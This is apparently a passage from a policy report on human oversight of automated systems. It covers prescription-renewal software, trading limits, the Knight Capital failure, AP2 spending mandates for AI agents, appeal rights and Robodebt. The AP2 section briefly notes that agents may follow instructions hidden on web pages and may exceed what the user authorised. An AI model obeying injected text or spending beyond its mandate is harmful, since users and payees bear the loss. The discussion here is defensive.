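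The reply gave a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, when physicians could still block a bad renewal. But it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the software would renew prescriptions without the new clinical decision the board considers necessary.

### The case for access

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues for continuing. It cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software can renew a prescription in minutes.

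Ordinary renewals are also less careful than the board suggests in its letter. Physicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists may supply another 30 days of a medicine, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Someone without a doctor may have to go without medicine if they can't use Doctronic.

This is a strong argument for testing the service, but it doesn't show that the service works. The estimate of 125,000 deaths covers every reason people fail to take their medicines, including cost, and faster renewals would help only some of those people. After three months, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because most measurements of them were due in later phases. It could have started sooner by asking patients whether they would have gone without their medicine if they hadn't used the service.

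### Records the software may not see

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues pointed out that public documents do not show that the software has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

For example, a patient who takes sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure may have a dangerous level of potassium in their blood and feel well. They could answer every question honestly and still receive a renewal. The physician reviewing the case might approve it too, because Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that missing records cause few errors.

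The AI office considered three responses in its memorandum. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or provide a free video appointment before any renewal. It could have Doctronic recommend both but let patients decline, recording their reasons. Or it could let Doctronic carry on as before. The office chose the second option, partly because it thought a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. But those people could have qualified through the free appointment, so fewer people would probably have lost access than the total without a regular doctor.

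The office also argued that records mattered less because the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the signed agreement includes sacubitril-valsartan and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic.

For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the memorandum proposed that the software ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures before each renewal. If the patient answered "yes" to any question, the case would go to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit after about 90 days and another review every six months. The office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug and improved its record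 requirements.

Extra checks for particular drugs are better than one rule for all 190. A missing blood test may be a good reason to have a physician review a blood thinner renewal, but it is no reason to delay renewing an allergy tablet.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Suppose that in phase three the software renews a blood thinner for a patient with an undiagnosed ulcer, who then has a serious bleed. If a physician had renewed it, the patient could complain about a named person with a licence and malpractice insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

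The agreement preserves the patient's right to seek compensation from Doctronic, and the company must protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims arising from the pilot. But the licensing division agreed not to discipline a physician for unlicensed or unprofessional conduct solely because the physician is the named prescriber and relied on the software. This protection applies only if the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. It is hard to blame physicians for cases they never saw, but in those cases the name on the prescription does not identify who made the decision.

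Doctronic's terms of service made a claim even harder. The version the AI office reviewed in May 2026 stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would almost always be $200, a small fraction of the cost of a hospital stay.

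The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap on damages for prescription renewals, because the software was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state later listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot. An August article by Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

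A patient who sues also needs evidence. Doctronic must log every decision point, but the agreement exempts its software from the state telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Other laws on health data still apply, but the state could easily have required Doctronic to give each patient a copy of the questions, the patient's answers and the reason for the decision.

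Doctronic has an AI malpractice policy, so an injured patient might recover some money. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said courts have not yet decided who is liable, mostly because the question has not come before them.

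## Limits and stop controls for systems that act too fast to review

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, physicians would still read 5 to 10% of the software's prescription renewals. Trading software can send more orders in a minute than a person could read in a week. Checking a sample of orders would help a trading firm find faults, but a fault could cost it millions of dollars before anyone had chosen the sample.

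At such a firm, nobody has final authority over an individual order, because the order takes effect before anyone could object. People can still have authority over the system as a whole by setting limits in advance, watching the totals and halting the system if something goes wrong. This gives them less control than approving each order, and it works only if the limits block orders automatically and someone is ready to use the stop function.

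### One order, from permission to restart

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares that trade at $20 each. The broker's algorithm splits this $2 million order into 200 smaller ones of 500 shares, so as not to push up the price. Under controls like those in US and EU rules, the order would go through these steps:

1. The broker's system checks that the fund's account has permission to trade these shares.
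2. It checks the price and size. If someone typed $200 instead of $20, it blocks the order.
3. It adds the $2 million to the fund's existing trades and open orders. If the fund has used $7 million of a $10 million credit limit, the order can go ahead. If it has used $9 million, the system blocks the order.
4. The algorithm releases the smaller orders to the exchanges, while a separate check ensures that they never add up to more than 100,000 shares.
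5. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team watch the totals and receive alerts about unusual activity.
6. If the algorithm repeats itself too many times, the system disables it. Staff can also halt it themselves.
7. The broker cancels any orders still waiting at the exchanges. If the algorithm has already bought 60,000 shares, the fund keeps them.
8. A designated employee switches the algorithm back on, ideally after finding the cause, comparing the broker's records with the exchanges' and lowering the limits for the first few hours.

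The first four steps can take a fraction of a second and don't need a person. Someone at the broker made the human decision earlier, when they chose the $10 million limit.

### Who controls the limits and the stop function

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its main rule on these controls, *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, in 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The European Commission's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

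| | US rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order goes out | Price, size, duplicates, and total credit or capital | Price, value, volume, number of messages, and the firm's own risk limits |
| Who controls a customer's limits | The broker | The firm that gives the customer access to the market |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk function watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
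| Stop function | Not mentioned by name | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Annual check | The chief executive certifies the controls | The firm assesses itself, and senior management approves the report |

The US rule requires the financial limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker may adjust them during the trading day, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). This is sensible because a customer who is losing money may badly want a higher limit.

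A trader inside the firm can have the same motive. The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, separates *soft blocks*, which warn traders but let them proceed, from *hard blocks*, which traders may not override. Traders should not split a large order into small ones to avoid a hard block, and any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance teams. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

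RTS 6 lets each firm decide who may use the stop function, but the firm needs a written policy on its use. Compliance staff must always have direct access to it or be able to contact someone who does. If the algorithm comes from another company, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

Restarting an algorithm is deliberately harder than stopping it. The system disables an algorithm that has repeated itself too often, and the algorithm stays off until a designated employee re-enables it.

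A firm cannot avoid these rules by having a trader approve each order. ESMA says trading is still algorithmic if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. As in the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the test is what the software determined rather than who took the final step.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had limits that did not block anything when its software failed in 2012. The software did not use AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

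Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

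In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The programme began on 1 August. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled", before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

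After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. Orders that reached the eighth activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept buying and selling. Senior staff soon saw a large position building, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg as well.

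SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on them and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

A second technician who noticed the missed server, or someone who acted on the emails, might have prevented the disaster, but only because of how this particular fault arose. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have protected the firm better, because it would have blocked the surplus orders whatever their cause. In its briefing, ESMA now expects firms to make this comparison when an algorithm splits an order.

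A limit on the total would have worked almost as well. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the surplus shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At a steady rate, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block would have taken effect within the first second. The block might also have interrupted some legitimate trading, because the account held other positions, but that interruption would almost certainly have cost far less than the $460 million Knight lost.

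The US rule had already applied to Knight for a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data, and had fixed little beyond that specific problem.

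### Signed spending mandates for AI agents

AI agents that shop and pay bills need similar limits, and these agents can go wrong in more ways. An agent built on a language model may misinterpret its instructions, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden on a web page. Telling the agent not to spend more than $1,000 is therefore weak protection, so something outside the agent has to enforce the limit.

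Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent itself as "a potential attacker". One example in AP2's documentation is a request to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The purchase would work roughly as follows:

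1. The agent repeats the request back. The user confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, on a screen that a language model may not control.
2. The user signs two open mandates, one covering what the agent may buy and the other how it may pay. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs it. The agent then signs closed mandates for that exact purchase.
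4. The seller checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the company that holds the user's card details checks the payment. Ordinary code has to make both checks.
5. If either company cannot resolve a condition, it can return the purchase to the user for approval. The card issuer can also ask the user to confirm.
6. The seller and the payment processor issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

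In AP2's other mode, the user approves the final basket. This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, while buying the tickets in the user's absence is A3. Many shoppers would apparently prefer to approve the basket, Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, users can limit the amount, the total budget, the sellers and the repeated use of a mandate. A computer can easily check these limits, but not an instruction like "close to the main stage". Unless someone turns that instruction into a list of acceptable seats, the agent could buy two terrible ones for $999 and still pass the payment checks. Companies have a similar problem with card limits, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out, because an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. PYMNTS's *Panel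 Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains that the bank may not notice, because it may see the amount but not what the customer authorised.

Permission may also be hard to withdraw. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, from a banking standards group that proposes its own alternative, objects that AP2 cannot revoke a running agent's access, so a compromised agent continues until someone notices. Short expiry dates reduce this risk but do not remove it. The current version of AP2 does provide signed mandates and receipts, so BIAN's claim that it leaves no evidence for disputes is too strong.

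AP2 is still mostly a specification. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that analyses websites, listed early pilots but no verified production use by a third party. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to prove what a user approved.

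AP2's requirements bind only the companies that adopt it. The card networks have so far concentrated on tools. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing agents' risks and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority updated its guidance in November 2026 for companies whose agents may be providing regulated financial services, according to *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). A properly regulated company can still set its agent's limit too high.

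Trading has firmer rules, which apply whether or not AI chooses the trades. Some firms use AI to generate signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders, often without human intervention. In guidance republished by the Dutch regulator AFM, ESMA tells firms to account for the risks of those signals when they set their limits. The AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, but AI trading is not currently on its high-risk list.

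### Value thresholds and a second person

A company can let an agent make small payments alone and require people to approve larger ones. A hospital might use these invented rules for an agent that pays suppliers:

| Payment | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 to a known supplier | Nobody, until the day's total reaches $5,000 |
| $500 to $10,000 to a known supplier | One employee |
| Over $10,000, or any payment to a new supplier or changed bank account | Two employees |

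Without the daily total, the agent could pay a $10,000 invoice in 20 parts and never need approval. Separate budgets for each supplier create a less obvious gap. If the agent may spend $500 a day with each of 40 suppliers, it can spend $20,000 a day, and every new supplier adds another $500. The payments company Dakota closes this gap in its software for agents by requiring anyone who adds a payee to set an overall ceiling if there isn't one. Only recognised signers can change a mandate.

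Two approvals help only if the second person checks something the agent did not produce. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with new bank details, two employees who read the agent's summary will probably both approve it. One of them should phone the supplier on a number the hospital already had. Phoning takes time, so the threshold has to be high enough that employees make a few careful calls a day instead of approving payments in bulk.

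### What a stop function cannot undo

A stop function cancels only what has not happened yet. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it already held billions of dollars of unwanted positions. How much damage occurs first depends on three delays:

damage before the halt = damage per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

Even if Knight had received an alert after five seconds, as EU rules now require, and someone had halted SMARS a minute later, the firm would still have built up about $160 million of positions, at $2.5 million a second. People are too slow to be the first protection against such a fault, as Bainbridge recognised for the fastest failures in chemical plants.

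A company can often delay payments to give staff time to catch problems. If the hospital's system holds every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours, staff can cancel it if they notice a problem during that time. Suppliers might have to wait a day, but an instant transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

Halting can also cause losses. A trading firm often buys one investment and sells another to offset the risk, and a halt between the two trades leaves it exposed to that risk. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have a plan for open orders and existing positions. Firms must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client, which should let them stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

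Staff should halt a system before they are certain it has a fault, even though an unnecessary halt costs money. If a halt costs $50,000 and a real fault would cost $2 million before anyone could confirm it, staff should halt the system whenever they think the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. They will rarely do so if their managers criticise them for false alarms. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In that guidance, a firm could set a trigger, such as trades exceeding customers' orders, and promise not to discipline anyone for acting on it.

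### Alarms without an owner and staff without practice

Knight's 97 emails went to a group, and no individual had the job of acting on them. RTS 6 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm. This helps because a trader may be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy, but each may rely on the other to watch it, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. Naming a senior manager as accountable doesn't solve this if that manager is unavailable when the alarm sounds.

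A safer design sends the alarm to one person on duty and, after perhaps 30 seconds without a response, to a second. If neither responds, the system halts itself. The firm should test this with unannounced alarms, since the people listed as on duty may not answer.

Once the system has stopped, people may have to do its work. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so many traders may have little practice trading manually. RTS 6 requires firms to train staff on their continuity plans and test those plans every year, but not to show that employees could trade manually.

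Even skilled staff could not replace most fast systems. If the hospital's agent makes 600 payments a day and an employee needs six minutes for each, a day's payments would take 60 hours by hand. Two employees working seven-hour days could make 140. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which 140 matter most, probably those for medicines and essential equipment, and keep a list of the suppliers and their bank details where staff can reach it when the agent is off. The two employees could also make the payments by hand one morning a month to stay in practice and check whether six minutes is a realistic estimate.

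## Giving the affected person access to a human decision

A deferral rule flags cases where the software has low confidence, and a reviewer can catch mistakes that are visible in the file. Neither helps much when the file is wrong. If a credit agency has recorded a stranger's unpaid debt under an applicant's name, the software may reject her loan application with high confidence, and an underwriter who reads the same record will probably agree. The applicant knows she never owed the money, and an appeal lets her take the case to a person even though nobody at the lender saw a reason to question it.

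### From refusal to corrected record

Suppose the imaginary lender also offers car loans and, unlike with mortgages, lets its software refuse them. An electrician applies for €12,000. The software refuses because her credit file shows an unpaid phone bill of €900. A good appeal would go through these steps:

1. The lender tells her the same day that its software has refused the loan, and explains how to ask for a person.
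2. The same message gives the main reason, names the credit agency that supplied the record, and says that the software would have approved the loan without the €900 debt.
3. She sends a letter from the phone company confirming that the debt belongs to someone with the same name and a different date of birth.
4. An underwriter reads her application, the credit file and the letter, and makes a new decision.
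5. The lender approves the loan, corrects its own records and reports the mistake to the credit agency.

The other steps depend on the second, because if the message said only that her credit score was too low, she would not know which document to send. The last step is easy to forget because she already has her loan. But if the agency's record stays wrong, the next lender's software will reject her application for the same reason.

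### What makes the second decision independent

The underwriter in the fourth step should have had no part in the original decision. Someone who has already confirmed a refusal has a reason to defend it and may read the file the same way again.

The underwriter also needs the original documents and the new evidence, because a summary written by the software would repeat the wrong debt as a fact. The underwriter must be able to reverse the refusal without asking permission from the manager whose team issued it. Otherwise, the team that refused the application would also control the appeal.

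Finally, the lender needs a deadline that suits the decision. A month may be acceptable for a car loan, but a house seller is unlikely to wait that long. If a decision would take away something a person already has, the organisation can delay the change until the appeal is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments.

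### Appeal rights in the EU

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a solely automated decision when the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to justify it. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain its own safeguards. Article 22(3) does not specify who should intervene or what they must read.

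The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what people must be able to find out before they contest a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

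The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so an agency cannot satisfy this duty by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The electrician's lender does this when it says it would have approved her without the debt.

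Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

This right is strong in law, but CK's case shows how hard it can be to use. Her dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The European judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

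Article 22(3) also has a more basic gap, because it covers only solely automated decisions. If an underwriter had read the electrician's file carefully before refusing her, the wrong debt would have misled the underwriter too, but the electrician would have had no right under this article to a second decision. The SCHUFA judgment narrows the gap where a lender relies heavily on a score, but it does not help someone whose underwriter made an honest mistake.

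The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of digital law. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop those changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own. The existing article therefore still applies.

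### The UK's revised safeguards

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires four safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

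Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), describes how human review of automated decisions should work. A borrower who is refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The reviewer should see all the relevant data, consider any new evidence and have the authority to change the decision. The lender has one month to act on the request, and can take two more months if the case is complex.

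The ICO also says spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review. Spot checks could miss the electrician's case, and a reviewer who did check it would not ask her about the debt.

Neither Article 22(3) nor the UK act expressly requires the reviewer to be different from the first decision-maker, but this matters less because a machine made the first decision.

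### US credit notices and state laws

Under US federal law, applicants who are refused credit have a right to know the reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision, but they have no right to have a person decide again.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B generally give a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. In the United States, the electrician could therefore get her record corrected, but she might have to apply again and let the same software decide.

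The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will add a right to human review when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader AI law that never came into force. The new act applies whenever software "materially influences" an important decision about someone, even if a person makes the final choice, which avoids the gap in the European rules.

After a refusal, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data, though not a score or prediction, and can request "meaningful human review". The act defines this more precisely than most laws. The reviewer must:

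- have authority to change the decision
- have training in how to conduct the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- understand the main factors behind the software's output
- not default to that output.

But organisations have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not require the reviewer to be someone who was not involved in the original decision. A lender could argue that reviewing its decision on a €900 loan would cost too much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists other limits. Health care organisations are largely exempt, and insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms generally count as compliant. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 that office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking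 enforcement action.

The act also leaves some doubt about how specific the reasons must be, since it requires the organisation to give the types and sources of data it used. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the state's draft rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need reasons specific to their own decision and a chance to investigate what may be wrong. If the lender told the electrician that it had used "payment history", the electrician would not learn that the history belonged to someone else.

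Colorado was still working on those rules in late October 2026. The draft kept the January start date, but the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay enforcement. As of May, a federal court had barred the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's planned request to block the law, or within 14 days after that ruling.

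California gives people a right to opt out of some automated decisions, but a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer, according to DLA Piper (2026). Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, because an opt-out means running a separate process for anyone who asks. When the state's privacy agency adopted these regulations in 2025, it gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. Unlike Colorado's law, the regulations do not cover insurance or public benefits.

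| Law | Which refusals it covers | Reasons | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Solely automated | On request | Yes |
| UK: 2025 act | Solely automated | Yes | Yes |
| US: federal credit laws | All credit refusals | Yes, sometimes only on request | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Materially influenced by software | A description of the decision and the software's role | Where commercially reasonable |

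### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best figures on appeals come from private Medicare Advantage plans. Insurers received nearly 53 million requests for advance approval in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, but insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals. The figures include refusals in which software played no part.

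About 470,000 refusals led to an appeal, and about 380,000 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals, so they stood.

Even if about 80% of appealed refusals are reversed, it doesn't follow that about 80% of all refusals were wrong, because people don't choose refusals to appeal at random. A doctor with limited time will fight for the patient with the strongest case, so the refusals that nobody appeals may be sounder on average. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because the doctor may have supplied a test result that was missing from the original request. The 90% error rate that the plaintiffs alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit has the same weaknesses, because they based it on reversed appeals.

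Even if every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the 3.6 million unchallenged refusals were wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were.

An insurer could narrow this range cheaply by having clinicians do blind second reviews of a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If they reviewed 400 and found 80 that should have been approved, the error rate among unchallenged refusals would probably be between 16% and 24%. Adding the successful appeals would put the overall rate at roughly 27%, which is far below 80% but would still mean more than a million wrong refusals a year.

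Trends in appeals are also hard to interpret. KFF reports that the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, which could mean that refusals got worse or that appealing got easier. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* puts the reversal rate for Medicare Advantage at 67%. Those data cover 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, but they come from a different reporting system, so the lower figure is weak evidence of improvement. The KFF analysis puts the rate at 47% for private insurers that manage Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The lower Medicaid rate might reflect better first decisions, weaker appeals or appeal reviewers who are more reluctant to disagree with their colleagues.

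### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme made people prove that the government's calculations were wrong.

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. Under Robodebt, the government compared these reports with people's annual income in tax records and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the government divided the annual income evenly across the period of employment in the tax records, often the whole year, and used the result to calculate a debt.

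Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. He correctly reported earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. If the tax record showed the job as lasting all year, averaging would give him an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, and he would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

The scheme did not use AI, and its central mistake, averaging incomes, was a rule that people had chosen. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, and staff did it by hand in the scheme's first year. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on it might not be lawful. Automation let the government apply the rule to far more people, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Computers matched the records, sent the letters and calculated many of the debts without anyone checking them. Staff had previously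 been able to ask employers for pay records when something looked wrong, but the new process left that work to the person accused of owing money.

Some people appealed and won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt, and he made similar rulings later that year. The government did not challenge these decisions in a higher court, where a loss would have affected everyone. The tribunal did not publish them, so other people could not rely on them. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after the first ruling.

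In 2021, the federal judge who approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

### People who do not appeal

Appeals help people who have time, confidence and someone to advise them. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 well-advised applicants and 1,000 others. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed, the lender corrects 240 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. The appeals process creates this gap even though the reviewers treat every appeal equally.

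Every refusal could be reviewed again automatically, but a second reviewer who reads the same file will often miss what the first one missed. In the electrician's case, both would see an unpaid debt. Medicare Advantage requires automatic review at a later stage. An insurer that rejects an appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Extending this to all 4.1 million refusals would take about 1.4 million hours at 20 minutes each, or roughly 800 full-time reviewers, which seems affordable for an industry that insures more than 30 million people.

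A better solution is to help people respond. The lender could phone anyone whose refusal depends on a single record and ask whether they recognise it. Asking before refusing would be better still, because the applicant would not need to appeal. A five-minute call would have settled the electrician's case. Applicants with more complicated problems may need an independent adviser, since the lender's staff have less reason to help them build a case against their employer.

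When a successful appeal reveals a software error, the most valuable remedy is to correct every similar case. An underwriter's mistake may affect only one applicant, but a lender's software that matches debts to people by name alone will repeatedly attribute other people's debts to applicants. The lender could search its past refusals for cases where the date of birth on the debt record differs from the applicant's, then contact those applicants without waiting for them to complain. To do this, it has to record why each appeal succeeded and keep the data behind each refusal.

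The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to monitor the outcomes of human reviews, because regular reversals may indicate a fault in the system. It would be safer to require organisations to search for similar cases whenever a reversal exposes a faulty rule or data source, and to send the results to a regulator. Otherwise an organisation can accept defeat in individual cases and keep using the same method on everyone else, as the Australian government did.

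## Naming who answers for the outcome

An organisation is less likely to keep using a faulty method if a particular person has to answer for it. With AI, several people usually contribute to an error, and each can blame another.

Suppose a hospital uses software to recommend doses of apixaban, a blood thinner, and a doctor approves each one. An 82-year-old patient's kidneys have worsened, so she needs a lower dose. The hospital's connection to its laboratory failed two days ago, so the software relies on a test from three weeks ago. The screen shows her kidney function as normal, without the date of the test. The doctor approves the full dose, and the patient has a serious bleed.

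The doctor approved the dose, the hospital left the connection broken, and the software's provider designed a screen that hid the age of the test. If the hospital's policy is only that "the physician makes the final decision", the doctor will probably take the blame, and the screen will still hide the age of tests from other doctors.

### Dividing responsibility in advance

The hospital could name a *system owner*, a manager who decides where the software may run and can suspend it. The owner would answer for the broken connection and for whether doctors have enough time to check the doses. This should be one person with a deputy, because a committee that meets once a month could not suspend the software between meetings.

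The doctor is the named decision-maker for this patient and answers for the judgement they made with the time and information they had. The contract with the provider should state which faults the provider must fix, how quickly it must report them and who pays if a fault injures a patient. Insurance also matters, because naming a responsible company does little for the patient if the company cannot pay.

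None of this works without a record of what happened. A signature shows who approved the dose, but not what the screen told them. A more useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the apixaban patient |
|---|---|
| Decision and time | Full dose approved at 10:42, supplied at 11:15 |
| System version and settings | Version 4.2, installed on 3 November |
| Data the system used | Kidney test from 21 October; no newer result received |
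| System's output | 5 mg twice a day, no warning |
| What the doctor saw | The dose and "kidney function: normal", without a date |
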